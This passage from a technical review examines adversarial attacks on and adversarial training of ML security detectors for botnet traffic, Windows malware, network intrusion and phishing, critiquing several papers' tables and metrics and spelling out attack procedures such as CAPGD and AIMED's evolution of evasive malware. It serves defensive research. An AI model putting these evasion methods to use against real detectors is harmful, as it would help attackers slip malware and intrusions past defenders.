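| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | Standard | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | Standard | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

PGD training stopped every FENCE attack on all three botnets, as FENCE training did. The Neris result is the most impressive because the undefended network failed against every attack. On Rbot and Virut, the undefended networks withstood most attacks.

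The numbers in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The text gives a robust accuracy of 99.70% for PGD, a gain of 96 points, and a gain of 95.30 points for FENCE. These match an earlier version prepared for anonymous review, which covered only one botnet dataset and reported robust accuracy of 3.70% for the undefended network, 99.70% after PGD training and 99.00% after FENCE training. Dyrmishi and colleagues apparently updated the table but not the text, though the conclusion is the same with either set of numbers.

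FENCE training lowered clean AUC by 0.9 points on Neris, 3.9 on Rbot and 8.1 on Virut, while PGD training lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The text also describes clean performance as unaffected, which is roughly true only for PGD. By the linear argument, FENCE training should have lowered AUC less than PGD training, since a constrained attack should leave the classifier freer to use features that the attacker can't change.

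The size of the changes made to the training examples may explain this better than the constraints do. FENCE also stops once it succeeds, but a single step can use much of the budget and move the example far past the decision boundary. On Neris and Virut, its examples were about four times as far from the originals as PGD's were. A fairer test would match the average size of the changes, as Erdemir and colleagues did. The table also has no error bars, and the Virut test set has only about 5,000 examples, so part of the 8.1-point loss could be noise.

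The paper also gives no false-positive rates for the hardened networks, which is a more serious gap. FENCE attacked only botnet examples, so a network that labelled all traffic malicious would have 100% robust accuracy. The AUC wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On Rbot, PGD training left the AUC at exactly 63.52% while robust accuracy rose from 84.85% to 100%. Raising every score by the same amount would produce that pattern and more false alarms. The unchanged AUC may be a coincidence, but a detector with an AUC of 63.52% ranks traffic so poorly that its false-positive rate matters a lot.

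Simonetto and colleagues found in 2023 that PGD training also protected a botnet-detection network against MoEvA2, so its effect doesn't seem to be specific to FENCE.

### Windows malware

The malware data contain 8,792 malicious programs and as many benign ones. Half of the benign programs are packed, meaning that a tool has compressed or encrypted their code. Malware authors often pack their programs too, so without packed benign examples a classifier might learn to treat packing as a sign of malware. Each program has 24,222 features describing, for example, its headers, the system functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. The classifier is a random forest of 100 trees.

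AIMED starts from a working malicious program and uses a genetic search to evolve altered versions of it. It runs the versions in a sandbox and favours those that still function and that the classifier labels benign. It needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals.

PGD can't attack a random forest directly because a forest has no useful gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same data, ran PGD against that network, and added the resulting examples to the forest's training set. They also used MoEvA2, which enforces constraints, and U-MoEvA2, a version without them. One constraint requires the number of imported functions marked as present to be less than the program's total count of imports. Each attack altered the same 1,500 malicious programs, and the researchers retrained the forest once on each set of altered programs.

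| Examples added in retraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy against AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| U-MoEvA2 | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Only AIMED's own examples helped. The undefended forest was tested on 1,069 programs, so PGD's gain of 0.58 points amounts to about six programs, which could easily be chance. AIMED's gain of 19 points amounts to about 200 programs. Clean accuracy even rose with AIMED, by 0.6 points according to the table, although the text gives 1.6.

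MoEvA2's failure is more relevant to the question of constraints. All of its examples satisfied the written rules, compared with 2% of U-MoEvA2's, but feasibility alone did not make the forest more robust.

Dyrmishi and colleagues then used additional malicious programs to increase the number of PGD, U-MoEvA2 and MoEvA2 examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but robust accuracy stayed flat. They conclude that unrealistic examples that don't help on a small scale never will, however much computing power is available. One random forest and one dataset are limited evidence for such a general conclusion. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, varied the data, features, classifier and training settings of Android malware detectors. They found that adversarial training can benefit meaningfully from more altered examples, and that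 realizable examples help to preserve clean accuracy but improve robustness only under some conditions.

The 95.24% also needs some caution because the test and training attacks were the same. AIMED changed 266 features in every example it produced. Some of these are probably what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, which change whenever a tool rewrites a file. The forest may have learned to recognize traces of AIMED instead of malicious programs in general. Running AIMED on benign programs would help settle this, since a forest that recognized the tool would flag those too. The concern has some support from the PDF experiments, where detectors trained on EvadeML's working files resisted EvadeML but often failed against other attacks.

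### Direction, distance and changed features

To explain why PGD worked on botnets and not on malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the altered examples in three ways. One is cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Another is a measure they introduce called aggressiveness. It divides the distance an attack moves an example by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour on the other side:

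$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x_{nn})}.$$

Here $x$ is the original malicious example, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $x_{nn}$ is the closest unaltered benign example that the classifier labels correctly. If $x_{nn}$ is 10 units from $x$ and the attack moves $x$ by 2, the aggressiveness is 0.2. Dividing by the distance to the neighbour makes datasets with different scales easier to compare.

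| Data | Attack | Mean cosine similarity to the realistic attack | Mean aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Neris | FENCE | 1 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 1 | 0.09 |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Virut | FENCE | 1 | 0.54 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Malware | U-MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Malware | AIMED | 1 | 42.26 |

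The attacks also differed in which features they changed. On Neris, PGD changed every mutable feature slightly, while FENCE left most of them alone, but both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent on port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. On malware, PGD changed almost all 24,222 features. Both versions of MoEvA2 changed only the byte frequencies, perhaps because the constraints on those are easy to satisfy. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features of the imported functions.

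They argue that infeasible examples protect a classifier when they shift inputs in the same direction as the real attack, by about as much, and change the same features. The evidence on features is fairly convincing. A random forest trained on MoEvA2's altered byte frequencies has learned nothing about altered imports. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise recommends that the attack used for malware modify programs directly.

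The evidence on direction is weaker. PGD, U-MoEvA2 and MoEvA2 all have a mean similarity to AIMED of 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.17, although PGD changed almost every feature and MoEvA2 only a small group. Such different changes are unlikely to make the same angle with AIMED's. Dyrmishi and colleagues may have compared the altered vectors themselves instead of the changes, which would explain the matching numbers and is consistent with their description of the measure. The three feature-space attacks moved the malware so little that their altered vectors are almost identical to the originals, so all three comparisons would amount to comparing the original program with AIMED's version of it. If so, the 0.88 on Neris shows only that the vectors altered by PGD and FENCE still pointed in similar directions, not that the two attacks pushed them in the same direction.

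The aggressiveness metric also has problems. The paper describes PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive because their means differ by at most 0.41, but on Neris and Virut one mean is four times the other. For malware, the table lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED. These values are probably swapped, since MoEvA2's mean is only 0.02. If so, a few extreme programs would account for most of AIMED's mean of 42.26. Such extremes can arise when a malicious program lies very close to a benign one, which makes the ratio's denominator tiny. AIMED's median might be far lower, though its examples did reach much greater distances than PGD's.

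The review version of the paper relied more on t-SNE, a method for plotting vectors with many features in two dimensions, than the final version did. It explained the botnet result by how close the PGD and FENCE clusters were in the plots. The final version reports that the distance between those clusters changed with t-SNE's settings, so the plots couldn't support that explanation.

### The containment argument

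The containment argument needs the real attack to stay inside the ball and the training to fix the model's errors throughout it.

The botnet experiment meets the distance condition by design, because PGD and FENCE had the same budget of 12. Stopping PGD early doesn't shrink the region it can search. As training pushes the decision boundary outwards, PGD has to go further to succeed, up to the full budget. The paper doesn't report robust accuracy against PGD itself, so it is unknown whether training fixed the errors everywhere. It did fix those that FENCE could find, and the prominence of a single feature probably made this easier.

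The malware experiment meets neither condition. PGD's budget was 0.1, much smaller than AIMED's largest changes, and the forest was retrained only once, on a different model's errors. PGD's failure therefore doesn't refute the containment argument. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

| | Botnets | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
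| Hardening | Adversarial training for ten epochs | One round of retraining |
| Model that PGD attacked | The classifier itself | A separate neural network |
| Distance allowed to PGD | Same as the test attack | Much less than AIMED's largest changes |
| Features | 756 traffic statistics | 24,222, including many yes-or-no features |

The number of features may itself matter. Bostani and colleagues found that adversarial training works better in dense, low-dimensional feature spaces, provided the model and the attack suit each other.

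When Dyrmishi and colleagues raised PGD's budget above 0.1, the largest distance it moved an example stopped growing, as one would expect if PGD stopped once it had fooled the neural network. Forcing PGD to go further would create a different problem for attacks with an aggressiveness above 1. Any ball large enough to contain such an attack's altered example also contains a benign program, so the classifier can't be robust over the whole ball. Training on the full ball therefore can't work for AIMED's most extreme examples, and the defender needs constraints or real altered programs to tell the attack apart from benign software. FENCE's average aggressiveness ranges from 0.09 to 0.54, which leaves room for a ball that contains a typical attack and no benign traffic.

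### Working malware and a neural network

A more recent experiment removes two of the differences between the botnet and malware cases. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used a neural network to detect Windows malware and ran PGD against it throughout the hardening. The experiment isn't a replication, because the detector turns each program into an image and adapts every month to new malware. PGD could change each pixel by up to 2 or 8 of 255 brightness levels. The realistic attack was MalGuise, which alters programs while preserving their function and has access only to the detector's score.

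PGD training protected detectors against PGD, which evaded the undefended detector every time but the best hardened one only about 3% of the time at the smaller budget. PGD training didn't consistently help against MalGuise. At false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, MalGuise evaded nearly all of the PGD-trained detectors about as often as the undefended one or more often. Training on MalGuise's programs cut MalGuise's average success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5% but gave no protection against PGD.

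So the malware result of Dyrmishi and colleagues wasn't just due to using random forests or attacking a separate model. But this result, too, may not contradict the containment argument. MalGuise makes large changes in a few places, and these probably exceed 8 brightness levels in the pixels they affect, which would put them outside the ball that PGD searched. The test also used only malware that all nine detectors in the study caught before the attack, which excludes the programs nearest the decision boundary. The attack succeeded only 13% of the time without a defense, so PGD training had little room to show an improvement.

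Training on feasible examples surprisingly took about as long as training on infeasible ones, which are used because they usually save time. Each monthly update took 0.76 hours with MalGuise's versions of recent malware, including the time to produce them on 30 parallel workers, compared with 0.71 to 1.08 hours for PGD training at the smaller budget and 0.24 hours without any defence. Each update used only 500 recent programs, including benign ones, so there was little malware to alter. With MalGuise training, detection of unaltered malware stayed within 4 points of the undefended detector's.

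It returned when Li and colleagues also altered the older malware in the training set. An update then took 18.4 hours, nearly all of it spent running MalGuise, and the detection rate on unaltered malware was 32 to 44 points lower. The altered programs had replaced the originals in training. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead added AIMED's programs to the originals, and their forest lost no clean accuracy.

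## Network intrusion detectors under different kinds of constraint

If the rules of network traffic already blocked most evasions, a defender wouldn't need to harden an intrusion detector. Two papers from the same group tested this on unhardened detectors and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* concludes that constraints don't make a detector robust, while Sheatsley concluded a year later that they do. Both papers enforced the constraints only in testing, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in their attacks.

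### Evasion through a handful of features

The earlier paper uses two public datasets of labelled traffic. NSL-KDD is a revision of a 1999 dataset and has 41 features per connection, while UNSW-NB15 is newer and has 48. The constraints are based on the transport protocol. A program records which features occur with TCP, UDP and ICMP in the training data, and the attack may use only those combinations. In NSL-KDD, TCP restricts the attacker far less than the other two protocols do.

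The attack is a variant of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the feature with the most influence on the classifier's output and changes it. If the new value doesn't fit the flow's protocol, the attack switches the flow to a protocol that allows the value and clears any features that protocol doesn't allow. In one run against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, at least 99% of the attacked flows in every category evaded detection, with about four features changed on average. The method did about as well on images of digits and road signs, where no such rules apply.

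A flow that has switched from UDP to TCP may no longer carry out its attack, so these examples are feasible but not necessarily realizable. To address this, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* adds an experiment that holds random sets of features fixed, on the reasoning that at least one set would contain the features the attack depends on. The experiment tests 317 malicious flows against 55,723 sets, for a total of about 17.7 million attempts. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled fewer than about 12 of the 41 features, but it was still just under 50% with five.

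This is an average over random sets, so an attacker who controls five particular features, such as packet counts and durations, could do better or worse. A feature like the service (web, mail and so on) also counts as one of the five, even though it offers many values to choose from. On the other hand, the 317 flows were those the network classified most confidently, which should have made evasion harder.

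The network was fragile partly because some values in the data, such as a particular chat service, occur almost only in benign traffic, and the attack used them repeatedly. In some cases the same change to three features made the network misclassify more than 80% of test inputs. As in the linear example, the number of rules matters less than which changes they rule out.

### Rules learned from data

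Sheatsley used an algorithm that learns the constraints from recorded examples. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some example breaks. Suppose the recorded flows use SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. The rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" survives because no flow breaks it, and it forbids SSH over UDP. The algorithm deletes the rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS" when it reaches a UDP flow that carries NTP. For continuous features, a clustering program first divides the values into ranges.

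How strict the learned constraints are depends on how many values a rule may list for each feature. With the longest lists, the surviving rules forbid every combination that is missing from the data, so the algorithm has memorized its examples. Sheatsley allowed one value per feature, which gives the most permissive rules and so the strongest attacker. This setting can miss real constraints. In the example above, no one-value rule survives, so SSH over UDP would be allowed. Even so, 5,330 rules survived on NSL-KDD and 1,995 on a set of phishing websites.

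Learned rules can also be wrong. When the algorithm learned from the training data alone, 1.7% of the genuine NSL-KDD test flows broke at least one rule, as did 0.45% of the phishing test data. If benign traffic broke the rules at the same rate as the NSL-KDD flows, a filter that flagged every violation would raise 17,000 false alarms per million benign flows. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

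The test attacks began with ordinary PGD, and a solver then tried to repair each example that broke the learned rules. It could change only the 20% of features that satisfied the fewest rules. If the solver found no valid vector, the example counted as correctly classified, on the assumption that a system that checks for invalid inputs would discard it.

Enforcing the rules in this way restored up to 34 points of accuracy, though that figure comes from the phishing data, not from network traffic. It also depends heavily on the scoring, which counted every example the solver failed to repair as correct. These failures made up about 40% of the PGD examples on that dataset and could account for the whole gain. The solver also used only the rules, not the classifier, so a repair could easily undo the evasion, as it did when Chernikova and Oprea repaired Carlini–Wagner examples.

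The constraints mainly defeat attacks that change every feature at once, and they do little to hinder an attacker who plans for them. A second attack takes steps like PGD's but changes only the most influential feature each time, as JSMA does. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the solver could repair almost all of those. For PGD, nearly 60% broke a rule. This fits the earlier paper, whose attack also changed few features.

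Sheatsley also tried enforcing the rules after every attack step and found that some inputs were in small, isolated regions of valid vectors that the attack couldn't leave. This may be real protection, or it may only hinder attacks that move in small steps. A genetic search such as MoEvA2 can jump between these regions.

### Rankings before and after filtering

Whether a test counts invalid flows can change which detector looks safest. Using NSL-KDD, Grini and colleagues ran standard attacks against a small neural network, then tried the resulting flows on seven other classifiers. They enforced constraints only in testing, by filtering the flows after the attack. The filter rounds yes-or-no features and keeps a flow only if its service and connection flag are compatible with TCP.

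The table gives "severity" before and after filtering. The paper doesn't define the term, but it appears to be the percentage of altered flows that a classifier gets wrong.

| Classifier | JSMA, before | JSMA, after | Carlini–Wagner, before | Carlini–Wagner, after | PGD, before | PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 | 25.55 | 35.84 | 25.55 | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Decision tree | 36.99 | 23.29 | 32.83 | 23.29 | 37.96 | 2.35 |
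| Random forest | 41.61 | 4.27 | 39.20 | 31.39 | 48.03 | 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 | 44.13 | 35.29 | 25.75 | 38.42 | 0.85 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 23.83 | 9.98 | 8.53 | 1.92 | 54.38 | 0.16 |
| CNN with LSTM | 25.84 | 7.84 | 10.14 | 0.53 | 53.80 | 0.16 |
| CNN with two-way LSTM | 23.05 | 5.14 | 10.53 | 0.44 | 37.92 | 0.16 |

Under JSMA, filtering moves the random forest from the worst of the seven detectors to the best, so someone choosing a detector from the JSMA results would reject the forest before filtering and pick it after. Under PGD, filtering moves the plain convolutional network from worst to joint best, and the forest becomes the worst. Under Carlini–Wagner, the forest is worst with or without filtering.

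The filtered ranking isn't reliable either. The nearest-neighbours classifier seems to get worse under JSMA after filtering, although only the set of test flows changed. The forest also scores 4.27 under four attacks, including JSMA and PGD, which is unlikely if the attacks still have much effect. The flows that remain after filtering may be so close to the originals that each classifier misses only the ones it would have missed anyway.

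The filter is also lenient, since it checks no relation between continuous features such as bytes and duration. A stricter filter would presumably delete more than the reported maximum of 80.3%. With a convolutional network as the target, PGD and three other attacks produced no valid flows. Grini and colleagues take this as a sign that complex models are more robust, but it may only mean that attacks that don't enforce the rules rarely satisfy them by chance.

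In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested unhardened detectors without enforcing domain constraints, using 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. Their random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered flows but fell to about 27% under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, one hundredth of each feature's standard deviation. A convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy, and they recommend such networks for hostile environments.

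That recommendation may not hold under constraints. Raj and colleagues attacked the forest with flows altered to fool the convolutional network, and these flows harmed the forest far more than the network. The 30 features include the flow's identification number and timestamp. If the forest had learned when the recorded attacks took place, a tiny shift in the timestamp could change many of its answers, though a real attacker would gain nothing from this. Zaro's random forest, which was far harder to evade, faced an attacker who couldn't change such features. The two studies also differ in datasets and scaling, but a fair comparison of the convolutional network and the forest would need the same restriction on the attacker.

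### Four types of constraint

Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, enforced the four familiar types of constraint in both training and testing: immutable features (here the protocol, service and connection state), valid values, relations between features, and similarity to real data. The relations include linear trends estimated from the data, and the similarity constraint keeps each feature's mean and standard deviation close to their original values.

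Some of these constraints aren't strictly rules of the domain. Real flows scatter around a trend line, so requiring an altered flow to follow the trend excludes some traffic that could exist. The last type describes a collection of flows, so it can't be used to check whether any single flow is valid. An attacker who sends one unusual flow hardly changes the average.

Alhussien and colleagues tested three attacks, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and ZOO, on UNSW-NB15 and on IoT-23, a collection of traffic from infected household devices. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are white-box attacks, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. In the untargeted mode, the attacks try to get both benign and malicious flows misclassified. Only the targeted mode, which tries to get malicious flows classified as benign, is evasion.

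On UNSW-NB15, the constraints cut the untargeted success rate of Carlini–Wagner against a neural network from 99.3% to 42.2%, and that of DeepFool from almost 100% to nearly zero. On IoT-23, DeepFool's success rate fell less, from 95.2% to 34.4%. ZOO, run against a decision tree, succeeded about 20% of the time with or without constraints.

The program ran each attack first and then imposed the constraints on the result, so the attacks didn't search for valid flows. DeepFool's success rate fell the most, probably because it stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any correction can push its examples back. After correction, about a fifth of the DeepFool flows and a quarter of the Carlini–Wagner flows were still invalid, and the success rate includes them.

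Whether an attack transferred depended more on the models than on the constraints. Unconstrained DeepFool flows built against one network had a 99.8% success rate against a second network that differed only in its training algorithm. Constrained Carlini–Wagner flows also transferred well between these two networks. Neither attack transferred well to a deep belief network, which has a different structure, and ZOO's flows rarely transferred.

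Alhussien and colleagues also ran JSMA under their own rules and under those of Sheatsley's group. JSMA succeeded less often under their own rules, which they interpret as greater robustness. But the stricter rules only gave the test attack fewer options, and a real attacker may be able to use some of the excluded ones.

### Retraining on constrained flows

The same study used adversarial retraining to harden the detectors. Altered flows made up 20% to 33% of the training data, and the exact share made little difference. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks on UNSW-NB15, in percent. In the constrained columns, both the altered flows added in training and the test flows are constrained, and in the unconstrained columns neither is.

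| Attack used for retraining | Attack used for testing | Model | Constrained, before | Constrained, after | Unconstrained, before | Unconstrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | Three-layer network | 42.2 | 9 | 99.3 | 7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | Six-layer network | 66.6 | 3.4 or less | 99.6 | 1.7 or less |
| ZOO | ZOO | Boosted trees | 35.4 | 7.2 | 37.0 | 4.8 |
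| Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Three-layer network | 47.7 | 45 | 99.3 | 33 |

The paper mixes fractions and percentages, so the low values here follow the more cautious reading. When the test attack was the one used in retraining, success rates fell below 10% with or without constraints. In the last row, which tests an unfamiliar attack, retraining prevented two thirds of the successful unconstrained attacks but hardly any of the constrained ones. This seems to be the main basis for the abstract's claim that adversarial training gives only "some resilience against constrained attacks".

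A likely explanation is that most unconstrained flows from the white-box attacks broke the rules, so a network trained on one attack's impossible flows could learn to flag impossible flows in general, including another attack's. Few constrained flows are impossible, so the network has to learn how each attack changes otherwise plausible traffic. If this explanation is right, the large drop from 99.3% to 33% has little practical value, because a simple validity check would catch many of the same flows.

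The last row may be unreliable, however. Constrained DeepFool flows almost never fooled the undefended network in the earlier tests, which contradicts a starting rate of 47.7%. The 99.3% beside it is exactly the rate for Carlini–Wagner, so the "before" and "after" figures may describe different attacks. If the true starting rate was near zero, a rate of 45% would mean that retraining on constrained flows made the network much worse.

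The gap also comes from the untargeted mode. In the targeted mode, which matters more for evasion, Alhussien and colleagues report that constrained flows improved robustness to an unfamiliar attack. In a related test, they retrained the six-layer network on DeepFool flows and tested it with Carlini–Wagner. Constrained flows did better than unconstrained ones in the targeted mode but worse in the untargeted mode.

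The study doesn't settle whether constrained training protects better against constrained attacks, because it doesn't appear to test a network retrained on unconstrained flows against constrained flows, or the reverse. Dyrmishi and colleagues did make that comparison for botnets. In this study, the test flows also came from attacks on the original models, not the retrained ones. It reports no clean accuracy after retraining, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

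### Layer-wise regularization

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective but not the attack. It does not enforce domain constraints in training or testing. Its method, LARAR, measures how much an attack disturbs each hidden layer of a network and is meant to give the most sensitive layers the strongest protection.

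Let $h^{(l)}(x)$ be the output of layer $l$ for a flow $x$, and $x'$ the altered flow. The layer's vulnerability score is the average over a batch of

$$\frac{\|h^{(l)}(x') - h^{(l)}(x)\|}{\|h^{(l)}(x)\|}.$$

A score of 0.1 means the attack typically changes the layer's output by a tenth of its size. LARAR adds $0.3\sum_l w^{(l)}\,\mathrm{LVS}^{(l)}$ to the loss, where $\mathrm{LVS}^{(l)}$ is the score and $w^{(l)}$ is a weight that the network learns along with its other parameters. It also attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer. The table gives accuracy on UNSW-NB15 in percent, with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

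| Training | Unaltered flows | FGSM | PGD | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.23 | 12.47 | 8.92 | 15.34 |
| Adversarial, without layer scores | 94.88 | 27.00 | 28.70 | 38.29 |
| LARAR | 95.01 | 31.45 | 33.18 | 42.51 |

LARAR gains about four and a half points over the other adversarial training method on FGSM and PGD, with no loss of clean accuracy. But the layer weights probably don't explain the gain, because they end up negative, which means a higher vulnerability score lowers the loss. Since the score is never negative, the easiest way for the optimizer to lower $w^{(l)}\,\mathrm{LVS}^{(l)}$ is to lower $w^{(l)}$, and no constraint keeps the weights from going below zero. They start at 1 and finish at $-19.29$ and $-19.12$.

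Nasir and colleagues interpret the larger negative weight as giving the more sensitive layer stronger protection, but the formula implies the opposite. The layer scores still fell during training, from 0.156 to 0.125 in the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 in the second. Other parts of the loss probably caused this, including one that directly penalizes changes in the last hidden layer. The extra classifiers may also have contributed. Fixing the weights at a positive value, or removing the term, would show whether the layer scores help.

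The PGD attack was also weak. It starts at a random point up to 0.3 from each original value and takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can move each feature by only 0.1 from there. FGSM moves the full 0.3 at once, which is probably why it did more damage to both hardened networks. LARAR also trained on flows from this short PGD attack, so a longer search might lower the reported accuracy and produce a better-trained network.

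The attacks that Nasir and colleagues ran can produce meaningless traffic, because their data store categories such as the protocol as numbers and an attack can move a flow to a value between two protocols. Limiting the change to each feature doesn't prevent this, though they argue that it keeps the traffic meaningful. Some of the errors in the table therefore involve flows that no computer could send, and accuracy against feasible attacks might be higher. Under the attacks they ran, LARAR was right less than half the time on a task with two possible labels, so always giving the more common label would have scored better.

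## Deep tabular models in TabularBench

Each of these intrusion studies used its own attack and its own rules, which makes their results hard to compare. TabularBench runs one constrained attack against more than 200 neural networks, some with adversarial training and some without. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, built it from five datasets. Two cover credit scoring and the survival of intensive-care patients, and the other three are security datasets from the group's earlier work:

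| Data | Examples | Malicious | Features | Rules relating features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 198,128 | 0.7% | 756 | 360 |
| Windows malware | 17,584 | about half | 24,222 | 7 |
| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | half | 63 | 14 |

The benchmark covers RLN, which the group also used in its 2023 experiments, and four other network designs for tabular data. TabTransformer uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, to interpret each category based on the others. TabNet selects which features to use at each of several steps. STG gives every feature a random on-off gate and learns which gates to keep open. VIME learns to fill in missing values before it learns to classify.

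XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a slightly higher AUC than all five networks on the phishing and malware data. The benchmark reports no attacks on XGBoost, so a company that prefers trees learns little about how well its own detector would resist them.

### How CAPGD and CAA work

The benchmark's attack is called CAA, for constrained adaptive attack. It begins with CAPGD, an improved version of the group's gradient attack C-PGD. CAPGD starts with much larger steps than C-PGD and shortens them only when progress stalls. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives the procedure:

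1. Start from the original example. A second run starts from a random point within the budget, in case only invalid vectors lie near the original.
2. Compute the gradient of C-PGD's objective (the loss minus the rule penalties). Take a step of size $\eta$ in that direction and project the result back into the permitted ball. Call this point $z$.
3. Combine the new step with the previous one, so that the attack keeps some of its momentum.
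4. Repair the vector by recalculating every feature that a rule defines by an equation.
5. Remember the vector with the highest objective so far.
6. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve $\eta$, then return to step 2.

With $g^k$ for the gradient scaled to length 1, $\Pi$ for projection and $R$ for repair, steps 2 to 4 are

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\, g^k\right),$$

$$x^{k+1} = R\left(\Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + (1-\alpha)(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)\right).$$

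The attack weights the new step by $\alpha = 0.75$ and the previous step by $1 - \alpha = 0.25$. If the new step would raise a feature by 0.20 and the previous step lowered it by 0.04, the feature rises by $0.75 \times 0.20 - 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.14$.

The step size $\eta$ starts at twice the budget, enough to cross the whole ball. CAPGD halves $\eta$ if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best objective hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and $\eta$ didn't change there.

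On an undefended TabTransformer trained on phishing data, C-PGD left a robust accuracy of 91.9% and CAPGD left 10.9%. CAPGD's adaptive step size accounts for much of the gap, since removing it raised robust accuracy to 34.6%. Removing the repair between steps had no effect on this network, probably because most of the phishing rules are inequalities or conditions, which the repair can't fix.

CAA then runs MoEvA2, a genetic search, on the examples where CAPGD failed. Against the same TabTransformer, MoEvA2 alone reduced robust accuracy to 18.2% in 75 seconds, while CAA reduced it to 8.9% in 17 seconds. On botnet traffic, CAPGD found no valid evasion of any undefended network, so all of CAA's successes there came from MoEvA2.

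The attack has an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and the benchmark counts any vector that breaks a domain constraint as correctly classified. Suppose a detector flags 936 of 1,000 phishing addresses, and the attack returns 500 vectors that fool it, of which 400 break a constraint. Only the other 100 count against the detector, so its robust accuracy is 83.6%. A network can therefore look robust just because the attack produces many invalid vectors.

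### Adversarial training on botnet traffic

Adversarial training succeeded most clearly with VIME on botnet traffic, where it raised robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0%. The model still detected 95.1% of unaltered botnet examples. About 99.7% of its alarms were correct with or without adversarial training, so the gain didn't come from flagging more traffic.

The 40,000-query search that Simonetto and colleagues ran in 2023 reduced the undefended VIME to 1.3% robust accuracy, but the adversarially trained VIME only to 90.7%. TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 95.3% with or without adversarial training, even under the longest search.

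TabularBench's networks probably trained on PGD examples that ignored the constraints, since their phishing and botnet results are the same as those of the 2023 networks, which trained that way. Simonetto and colleagues didn't train any networks on constrained examples for comparison, and the phishing networks remained fairly easy to evade, so their 2023 conclusion that unconstrained examples are sufficient is too strong.

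### The cost in false alarms on phishing

The paper's main results give clean accuracy for the malicious class only, which makes it a detection rate. By this measure, adversarial training cost nothing on the phishing data. The appendix also gives accuracy over both classes, from which one can work out the false-positive rate. When the classes are equally large, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign addresses that the network passes, so

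$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 + \text{detection rate} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

All values in the table are percentages, and the false-positive rates are rounded.

| Network | Training | Detected, unaltered | Robust accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Standard | 93.6 | 8.9 | 6 |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 93.9 | 56.7 | 8 |
| RLN | Standard | 94.4 | 10.8 | 6 |
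| RLN | Adversarial | 95.2 | 56.2 | 9 |
| VIME | Standard | 92.5 | 49.5 | 7 |
| VIME | Adversarial | 93.4 | 69.8 | 8 |
| STG | Standard | 93.3 | 58.0 | 9 |
| STG | Adversarial | 94.3 | 90.0 | 22 |
| TabNet | Standard | 93.4 | 11.0 | 5 |
| TabNet | Adversarial | 99.5 | 91.8 | 59 |

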